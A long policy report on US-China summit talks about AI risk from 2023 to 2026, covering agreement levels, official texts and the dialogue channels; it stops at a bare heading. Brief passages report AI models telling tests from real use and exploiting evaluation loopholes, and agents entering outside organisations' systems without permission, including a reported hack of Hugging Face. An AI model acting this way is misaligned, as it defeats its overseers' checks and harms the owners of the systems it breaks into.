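# International agreement on limiting AI risks and the US-China leaders' talks on AI safety

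## The risks at issue and what counts as an agreement to limit them

Governments are trying to agree on how to keep the most capable AI systems from causing serious harm. The United States, China and other countries signed a declaration on these risks at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India. In 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the issue in person, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

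By early December 2026, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a line for warning each other of incidents. They had not agreed to any limits on what companies in either country may build. How much agreement this amounts to depends on which risks are considered and what counts as an agreement.

### Frontier AI and "super intelligence"

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions and summarising contracts, whereas older systems usually did one. Writing rules for frontier AI is awkward because the models that qualify keep changing. Many lawmakers deal with this by setting a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

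*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led study from the World Internet Conference, bases its definition on capability alone, with no such figure. The definition covers both specialised and general models, as well as the robots and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help) that developers build on them. An inspector with the right records can check a figure, but it goes out of date. Capability standards avoid that problem but require someone to test the model and everyone else to trust the test.

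American documents also use confusing terminology. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in American law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, a definition broad enough to include a spam filter. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress, but existing statutes keep their old wording until Congress changes them.

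Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. Today's models do not meet that description, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The same article mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban the development of superintelligence. Under the executive order's definition, that bill would also ban spam filters. So when the White House announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, it means talks about AI in general, and the name does not show that the two governments are negotiating over machines smarter than people. From here on, this report uses "AI" except in quotations.

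### Misuse, loss of control and military escalation

Misuse is the most familiar of the three dangers that governments raise. It occurs when a person uses an AI system to do harm that they otherwise could not do or afford. Cyberattacks and biological weapons get most of the attention.

On the first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found growing evidence that criminals and groups associated with states use AI tools in real attacks. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, which was mandated by the Bletchley summit. Much of its evidence on this point comes from security analyses by AI companies, which see little misuse beyond that of their own products. Fattahi (2026), in a summary also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that AI agents have reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, though a competition is a more controlled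 setting than a defended network.

The biological evidence is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a weapon, which is not the same as finding that they would. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays another part of the assessment, that great uncertainty remains about how much the real-world risk has grown, since producing such a weapon involves practical barriers that a model's answers do not remove. Fattahi also cites a figure of 23% for the share of high-performing biological AI tools with potential for misuse. Many of these tools are specialised, so they can fall within the World Internet Conference's definition of frontier AI but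 outside a definition that covers only general-purpose models. The choice of definition therefore determines whether a limit would apply to them.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises loss of control as the possibility that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very costly. It calls this risk "hypothesized". In the most directly relevant finding, Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could escape notice before release. This matters for diplomacy as well as engineering, because an agreement that depends on test results can be no more reliable than the tests.

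Their assessment dates from February 2026. Tom's Hardware, writing after the September order, refers to numerous security incidents in which AI systems went "rogue". It also notes that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, lists "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in its prospectus for a share offering. Lawyers include many possible risks in such lists, so the entry is not a forecast. The World Internet Conference includes loss of control among its catastrophic risks and says the conditions that could trigger such risks are not well enough understood. It still recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the option of shutting a system down. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. They state that the study represents no country's position, but it shows that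 some Chinese researchers and companies worry about losing control of AI.

Military escalation is the danger that an AI error, or the speed of AI-assisted decisions, starts or widens a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than an adversary can. He said commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions stay with people. He also acknowledged a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error would trigger or prolong a war.

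That concession matters because the major scientific assessments do not supply the missing evidence. The World Internet Conference deliberately leaves out military uses, and the risk chapters of Bengio and colleagues have no heading for them. The case therefore rests on expert judgement, which may well be right but is weaker support than exists for the other two groups. Yet this is the risk on which Trump and Xi have reportedly come closest to an understanding. One reason may be that governments would be restraining their own armies, whereas a limit on misuse or loss of control would have to reach private companies and their users.

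### Why the United States and China weigh most

Frontier models need very large numbers of specialised chips, and most of that computing power is in the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman et al., 2025) attributed about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset to the United States and about 15% to China. These shares are a rough guide, because the figures are more than a year old and the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total. They also do not show who can use the machines, since a company can rent computing power abroad.

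The gap between the two countries' best models is smaller than those shares suggest, and the parties describe it differently. Trump told reporters in September that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", then added that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He offered no measurement and was explaining why he would not share technology. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compares models across many benchmarks, put the average Chinese lag between 2023 and 2025 at about seven months, with a range of four to fourteen months. A three-year average is a poor guide to the gap in any given month, but a lead of "two years" is well outside that range.

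Xi prefers to speak of the two countries as equals. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* quotes him at the White House describing both as "leading nations" in AI with "the capability and responsibility" to keep it under human control. His practical point is hard to dispute, since no limit could do much without both countries. A limit that left out either would not cover one of the two main sources of frontier AI, and the country that accepted it would be restricted while the other continued. A limit between these two alone would not settle everything, because models and chips can move to other countries.

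### Four levels of agreement

Officials and newspapers use "agree" for very different things. Asking what a government would have to do to break an agreement helps distinguish them.

In a **shared concern**, two governments acknowledge the same problem but promise nothing about it, so there is no commitment to break. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives a non-AI example from the September summit. The White House said the leaders discussed North Korea but did not elaborate.

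A **shared principle** is a common statement of how states ought to behave. At the same summit, CBS News reports, both governments said that no country should charge tolls on international waterways. A state could violate that principle, but the two governments did not say who would judge a violation or what would follow. The American fact sheet also did not mention the Strait of Hormuz, the waterway at issue.

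A **working procedure** gives named people something to do. One example is the US-China Board of Trade, which the leaders chartered in Beijing in May and which began operating in September. Through it, the two sides reached consensus on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. A government breaks a procedure by missing meetings or not answering the phone. Governments can also announce a procedure before it is in place. In September the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but they had not yet signed it.

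In this report, an **enforceable limit** forbids something definite, gives the other parties a real chance of detecting cheating, and provides some penalty for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with both the United States and China as members, is a good example. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons, a standing organisation in The Hague inspects military and industrial sites, and the members can suspend a violator's rights or take the matter to the United Nations. Enforcement against a great power is still doubtful, since the United States and China can each veto action in the Security Council.

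Governments do not have to reach these levels in order. Two adversaries can run a hotline while agreeing on hardly anything else. An agreement's level also does not determine its legal force. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 is a binding treaty, but it has no inspectors and gives its members little means of enforcing it. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining.

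### What the documents bind governments to

Five kinds of document come up again and again in reports of these talks.

| Document | Who writes it | What it binds a government to |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | One government, after a meeting | Nothing; it is that government's own summary |
| Fact sheet | One government, usually as a list of results | Nothing in law, though a broken promise in it can embarrass |
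| Joint statement | Both governments, which negotiate a single text | As a rule a political commitment only |
| Declaration | Often many governments, typically at a summit | As a rule a political commitment only |
| Treaty | States, which negotiate the text and then consent to be bound | A legal obligation, for as long as the state remains a party |

A document can be legally binding whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement because of their content. Such cases are unusual, and governments know how to word documents to avoid legal duties. Under the US Constitution, a treaty also needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. Presidents can make other binding agreements without that vote, but a president who wants quick results from a summit has good reason to prefer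 a fact sheet.

Readouts and fact sheets need careful reading because each side writes its own. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither point, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In September both governments addressed Iran, and CBS News describes their common ground as a call for Iran to honour its stated commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The American fact sheet, as reported by the Korea Times, made the stronger claim that the leaders agreed Iran can never have one.

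A point that appears in only one side's text is weaker evidence of agreement than one that appears in both. The government that publishes it has an audience at home and an interest in showing results, while the other has made no public commitment and can drop the point later without contradicting its own text. The omission does not prove that the other government rejected the point, since a foreign ministry may leave something out because it is minor or awkward to admit. But a reader who has only one text cannot tell whether the point was rejected or left out for one of these reasons.

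The AI results from September show the difference. Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents, so that agreement is well supported, although the channel is still vague. In the CBS News report, only the White House claims that the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence."

The November understanding on military AI is less well documented than either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents his account alongside one from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it is a broader proposal from one leader, and the Xinhua report does not mention military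 decisions or Trump's answer.

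## How AI reached the agenda of US-China leaders' meetings

The Shenzhen statements came at the end of a process that normally begins months before two presidents meet and works in much the same way for soybeans, fentanyl and AI. First, an event at home makes a subject hard for a government to ignore. Officials from the two sides then meet, often several times, to learn what the other would accept, and they write a few sentences that both leaders can approve. After the leaders meet and approve them, each government publishes its own account, and the wording can diverge again.

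Officials do most of the negotiating because the leaders have so little time. The formal meeting in Shenzhen lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By the Chinese account, it covered Taiwan, trade, farm goods, energy, drugs, the return of illegal immigrants, telephone fraud and AI. An agenda that long leaves only a few minutes for AI, which is too little time to draft rules for it. But a president can tell his own government that the subject matters, which gives officials permission to spend time on it and a deadline for showing results.

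The published wording often indicates how much preparation took place. After the September summit in Washington, the White House described a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to The Korea Times. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the purpose as "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits". Two press offices are unlikely to have chosen such similar wording independently, so officials had almost certainly agreed on a text beforehand. The accounts of Shenzhen do not share wording in this way.

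American and Chinese presidents met in person six times between November 2023 and November 2026.

| Meeting | Who prepared the AI item | American account | Chinese account | Level of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | National security adviser Jake Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi | Address the risks of advanced AI through government talks | Set up a government dialogue on AI | Shared concern, with a promise of talks |
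| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Sullivan and Wang | Humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Shared principle |
| Busan, 30 October 2025 | No sign of a prepared AI item; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared the trade deal | No AI item among the results with China | Xi named AI as one possible area of cooperation | None |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | American officials planned to raise a channel; no lead agency named in China's announcement | Beforehand, an official spoke of opening a channel; the later fact sheet opened with "strategic stability" | The leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI | Shared concern, with a promise of talks |
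| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Bessent and He, within the trade consultations | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The same, without the term "super intelligence" | Working procedure, announced but not yet in place |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | The same trade consultations | No written account by 20 November; Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", Bessent of human involvement in military decisions | Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for human control | Shared concern in writing; a shared principle if Bessent's account is right |

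### Woodside and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi met at an estate in Woodside, California, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. ChatGPT had made AI a public issue a year earlier, and both governments were writing their first rules for such systems. Sullivan and Wang had spent several months preparing for the meeting in private sessions in Vienna, Malta and Washington.

An item can also drop off the agenda during preparations for a meeting. A few days before the Woodside meeting, the South China Morning Post reported that the two leaders would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge. Instead, both governments announced that their officials would talk about AI, which is easier to agree to because it commits neither side to any position in the talks.

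Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the US National Security Council and State Department met a delegation led by the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America. So the people who had put AI on the leaders' agenda, or their subordinates, also held the talks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the outcomes of the whole effort modest.

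In Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi revived the nuclear part of the abandoned pledge in a narrower form, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It had taken a year to reach, including a visit by Sullivan to Beijing in August 2024. The timing was bad for follow-up because Biden had two months left in office and the officials who had negotiated the commitment were about to leave with him.

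### Busan and Beijing

Tariffs and rare earths had displaced most other subjects by the time Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea. Bessent and He had negotiated the outline of a truce in Kuala Lumpur a few days earlier. The Chinese side mentioned AI only in a list. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025), Xi named it as an issue on which the two countries could work together, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases.

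*President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the White House fact sheet on Busan, contains no reply to Xi's mention of AI. The Chinese commitments it lists concern fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, chip makers and access to China's market. The closest to AI is the promise to stop retaliating against American semiconductor companies, which concerns chips as goods to be sold. The omission doesn't establish that Washington turned Xi down, since a passing mention in a list hardly requires an answer. But neither account describes an agreement on AI, and nothing had visibly replaced the working relationship that Sullivan and Wang had built around the subject.

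Concern about one AI system, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, put AI back on the agenda. By spring 2026, people in industry and government had come to see the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a press report from the week of Trump's visit to Beijing. An American official told its reporters that the administration wanted to use the leaders' meeting to "open up a conversation" and that the two countries should have a channel of communication on the matter. The official said nobody had yet decided what form the channel would take or how formal it would be.

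This is the best evidence in the sequence of what moved a government to act. The official described the plan before the meeting, when there was no result to justify, and the report links the plan to a particular model. But the official is unnamed, so readers cannot tell whether the view was the president's or one department's.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 17 May, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Its first item is an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase China has used at every meeting since. The account of the AI result comes from the Chinese side. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), dated 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun says the two leaders had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would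 hold a dialogue on it.

Guo said this in answer to a question at a daily briefing, four days after Trump's visit ended. He gave no date, participants or topics. The commitment was therefore similar to the one made at Woodside two and a half years earlier, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares it with the 2024 Geneva talks. Chinese analysts were more positive. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with putting AI issues on a more pragmatic footing. That may be fair compared with Busan, where AI was mentioned only as one item in a list.

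### The calls for a slower pace

During the summer, AI agents being tested at American companies gained access to outside organisations' computer systems without permission. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argued in September that these incidents made the timing of the coming US-China talks critical. It wanted officials to focus the talks on the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also concluded that the incidents had made sustained communication more important.

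*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of AI companies, called for slower development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

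Companies rarely ask for limits on how fast they develop their own main product. These companies may have done so partly because a coordinated slowdown suits those already ahead, but their motive matters less here than whether the presidents took any notice.

The sequence of events gives little support for the idea that the essay was a cause of Trump and Xi's talks at the White House, which took place twelve days after it appeared. The leaders had agreed to a dialogue in May, before the summer's incidents and well before the essay, and the American official quoted that month was already talking about a channel. In September the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel, which was the May plan in more detail.

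The content of the AI passages that the two governments published also suggests that the industry's appeals did not shape the result. The passages do not mention the pace of development or outside evaluators, which were among the things the industry had asked for. Trump publicly rejected the central idea of the appeals. CBS News quotes him at the time of the summit as insisting that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

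The incidents are somewhat more likely than the essay to have had an influence. In May the official had described a general conversation, but in September the governments tied the channel specifically to "incidents", a word that fits the summer's events better. Officials may have narrowed the channel because of those events, but this is an inference from one word. The think tanks that linked the incidents to the talks were recommending what officials should discuss, rather than reporting what had persuaded anyone.

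### Washington, and the move to the Treasury

The weekend before Xi arrived, Bessent met Chinese officials to prepare for the summit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel. The White House published the result late on Friday night, as Xi's visit ended, and China's Foreign Ministry issued its own version on Saturday as part of an eight-point consensus. The steps from preparation to matching texts are easier to follow for this summit than for the other five meetings.

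The leaders' remarks were further apart than the texts. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) summed up the day as Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. In the Foreign Ministry's account, which Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026) quotes, Xi proposed that the two sides jointly prevent "abuse and misuse" of AI. He also told Trump that they should combine their strengths and stop putting up barriers against each other in the field. Because the US restricts chip sales, the second request is hard to separate from trade, and Beijing also uses talk of AI risk to raise the issue of access to technology.

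A smaller disagreement was over what to call the technology. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the reply from China's Foreign Ministry that China "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties can seek consensus as the technology develops. The ministry continued to use the term "artificial intelligence" afterward.

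Responsibility for US-China talks on AI has shifted since 2024 from security and diplomatic officials to economic ones. Under Biden, the national security adviser, the State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry handled the issue as part of their work to avoid war and manage relations between states. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent and a Chinese vice premier in charge of economic affairs handle it, in consultations that are mainly about tariffs.

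AI may have fallen to Bessent and He partly because nobody else was clearly in charge of it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least nine American bodies with something to contribute on frontier AI, among them the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department, the State Department and the Treasury. It finds that none of them is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, let alone for diplomacy with China about the risks. An executive order of June 2026 began to build a classified process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. In China, responsibility is similarly spread over the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the armed forces. Bessent and He already had a working relationship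 and regular meetings, so AI could be added to their agenda. The Treasury also had a reason to be interested, since banks were among the targets that people feared Mythos could break into.

The main advantage of this arrangement is that the trade consultations do take place. The Board of Trade, for example, held its first session by video on 13 November, less than two months after the Washington summit. Officials who have to meet about tariffs will find it harder to let an AI dialogue lapse through neglect. Bessent also has Trump's attention, which a mid-level arms control official would not.

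One disadvantage is that finance officials and trade negotiators don't test AI models, so they depend on specialists from agencies that do not report to them. Another is that once AI safety is negotiated alongside tariffs and chips, either side can withhold cooperation on it to get something else. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio were beside Trump in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg story, reports that their departments had helped draft the restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips that Washington announced three days before the meeting. Bessent is thus asking China to cooperate on AI incidents while helping to limit its supply of AI hardware. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week.

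Security channels between the United States and China have been at least as easy to break as trade channels. China cut off military and climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to the island. The AI dialogue was therefore not safer with the diplomats, but its move to the Treasury changes the likely cause of a break. A dialogue run by Bessent and He is still exposed to a crisis over Taiwan, and is now also exposed to the end of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two sides extend it.

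Tsinghua CISS also criticizes its own country for not publicly setting out an agenda or specific objectives for the renewed dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed items. Xi has nonetheless been the more eager of the two leaders to talk about AI safety, in Washington and again in Shenzhen.

### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

China published a readout within hours of the Shenzhen meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the relationship of strategic stability. In a separate passage on AI, given in English by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

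Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* reports that, according to the Chinese text, Trump welcomed more cooperation on agricultural products, energy and "super intelligence". The text uses Trump's preferred term for AI in his remarks and the usual term in Xi's. Xi spoke about risk, while Trump mentioned AI alongside agriculture and energy as an area for business.

Trump had spent part of that day arguing against AI regulation. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) covered his remarks around the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit that had brought him to Shenzhen. He did not hint in those remarks at a deal with China to restrain the technology.

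On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump told reporters that the problem with the term "super intelligence" was that "it may be too super", then said, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story, calls this a new move for a president who had been adamant that regulation would hold back American companies and help China. It also reports that he didn't say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country.

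The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. He listed this among the major achievements of the trip, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also insisted that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

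Trump may have been referring loosely to the understanding that Bessent described, in which case the "guardrails" would apply to armies and not to companies. Or he may have meant further rules for AI in general, which are still to be written. The second reading is slightly more likely, because "we're going to do" suggests something in the future, while Bessent spoke of something the leaders had already agreed. But Trump speaks too loosely at press briefings for his phrasing to be strong evidence.

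Trump's rejection of global regulation does not necessarily contradict the announcement. An arrangement for "the two of us", as he put it, would leave out the United Nations, the European Union and everyone else. It could also consist of separate rules that each government applies to its own companies, with no common text. Such rules might still be strict, but nothing else Trump said that day suggested that he favoured restraint. In the same appearance he promised to keep pushing for data centres in the United States and threatened to penalise companies that build them abroad.

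Without an American text, nobody can settle the matter. Bloomberg's story from Shenzhen notes that the United States had not yet published its own account of the talks, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published on 20 November, also found no White House readout. In September, by contrast, the White House published a fact sheet on the day Xi's visit ended, and its passage on AI matched the Chinese one. After Shenzhen, the American record on AI consists of a few sentences spoken by two men the next day, and the Chinese record does not mention guardrails. If officials had negotiated a text in advance, both governments would have had every reason to publish it. It is more likely that the idea came up in conversation between the leaders, or that Trump read more into Xi's general appeal than Xi intended.

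The remark still has some value. Summits normally ratify what officials have prepared, but a president can also announce a result first and leave his staff to produce it. Trump has now said in public that AI may be too powerful and that he and Xi will do something about it together. American officials who want an agreement can quote him, which they could not do in September.

The same NPR story mentions two domestic pressures that may have prompted Trump's remark. Growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown in that month's midterm elections that they opposed unrestrained data-centre construction. As with the summer's essay, however, the only evidence of a link is the timing. Trump gave no reason beyond his joke about the name.

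### What is planned for Miami

The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his golf resort in Doral, near Miami. They have planned around this calendar since May, when each promised to support the other's summit. The frequency of the meetings helps explain why AI has stayed on the agenda. With four meetings planned in eight months, officials constantly needed something new to report, and a dialogue on AI is easier to offer than a concession on tariffs or Taiwan.

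The governments have announced the Miami meeting and, from Shenzhen, an action plan on strategic stability, but they have not specified the plan's contents or timetable. The plan is the most obvious place for a written AI commitment, though neither side has promised to include one. Trump set no date for his guardrails. As part of the G20's preparations, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, addressed delegates at an innovation meeting in North Carolina on 1 September. Unlike a bilateral deal, a G20 statement would have to be accepted by all the members, and Trump has just rejected global regulation.

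Other issues will compete with AI for time. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Xi's team needs to "negotiate night and day" over export controls with the friendlier parts of the administration before Miami. The tariff cuts the two sides agreed to in September still had no start date after Shenzhen. The truce expires less than a month after the G20, and a new Congress takes office in January, with Democrats promising to press for tighter chip controls.

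Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's security centre, told The Straits Times in November that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough capacity for officials to handle disputes without calling in the presidents each time. By that standard, the signs of progress to look for in Miami are a named official on each side, a date for the next round of talks, and a written description of when either government would use the incident channel.

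## The official US-China talks on AI

American and Chinese officials have held two acknowledged rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. The two governments promised another round for November 2026, but there is no public sign that it took place. Any limit on AI that covered both countries would probably have to start in talks like these.

### Geneva, May 2024

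The Geneva meeting took place on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from technology ministries.

American officials set low expectations beforehand, telling reporters that the talks would not promote technical cooperation or joint research of any kind and that American controls on technology exports were not up for negotiation. The talks were for each side to explain how it thought about AI risk.

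Each side published its own account afterwards. The Americans said they had compared approaches to safety and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules. Neither delegation could settle the other's complaint, because Yang did not run China's surveillance systems and Chhabra had helped design the chip controls that China was protesting against.

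The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for a second round. When Jake Sullivan visited Beijing that August, the Chinese account of his talks with Wang Yi mentioned holding one "at an appropriate time". It never took place, and neither government has fully explained why. Timing is one likely reason, since the US election was ten weeks away and the Trump administration that took office in January 2025 discarded much of Biden's AI policy. Another likely reason is that the two sides wanted different things from the talks. Americans who followed them complained that China had sent diplomats who specialised in the United States, when Washington wanted to talk to people who understood the models. China wanted to discuss chips, which the Americans had ruled out in advance.

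### New York, September 2026

The next official talks came more than two years later, as part of a trade negotiation. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters first reported the talks on 21 July, and they were expected to cover the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. Some Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, and they expected tighter controls on Chinese AI to follow.

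Scott Bessent and He Lifeng met on Sunday 20 September at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase. Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* reports that the meeting lasted about eight hours and included US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Li Chenggang, China's international trade representative. All four are trade or finance officials. The trade truce was also on the agenda, and neither side has said how much of the day was spent on AI. The state news agency's account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end.

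This may not have been a "first dialogue". That evening Bessent told reporters that the two sides had discussed setting up a mechanism to be called the "US-China AI dialogue" and had agreed to meet again. Four days later China's Commerce Ministry announced that Bessent and He had held the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations (Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*; Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 28 September the ministry said that this session had covered the risks and benefits of AI (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The two accounts can both be true, but the conversation was probably mostly about procedure. The ministry's count also leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva.

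Bessent had given more detail on CNBC on 21 September, the day after the New York meeting. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he wanted the two sides to discuss protocols and agree on "what the leading AI dangers are". His examples were agents that nobody can control and non-state groups that use AI for cyberattacks. These are easier to discuss than surveillance or chips, over which the two sides had traded complaints in Geneva, because neither example requires either government to admit that its own conduct is a danger.

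In the same interview, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. He said that AI companies "can slow down anytime they want to". On this view, restraint is mainly up to the companies, which leaves fairly little for governments to decide in talks with each other.

### One dialogue under two names

The AI passages in the two governments' September texts are so close that the differences are easy to see.

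| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
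| Incidents | The two countries agreed to establish a communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |

The American wording comes from the fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times, and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

The difference in names matters least. Bessent had said "AI dialogue" on the Sunday, so the American name changed within five days. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so both names refer to the same subject. The difference could cause trouble if the two sides ever had to sign a single text, because a limit on "SI" or "AI" would need a shared definition, and neither passage contains one.

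The date matters more, because "by November" could mean that the exchange had to happen before the month began, while "in November" allowed any day up to the 30th. On 28 September the Commerce Ministry said "before the end of November", which is probably what everyone meant. The Korea Times said the American phrase apparently referred to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent had also spoken of senior officials meeting there in about two months. It was therefore never quite clear whether the "next exchange" was a separate session for officials or a conversation on the sidelines of a summit.

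Neither text specifies who takes part, how often they meet or what they should produce, so a government could comply with either one by joining a single discussion. The Commerce Ministry gave the names of the two leaders two days later.

### Whether the November exchange took place

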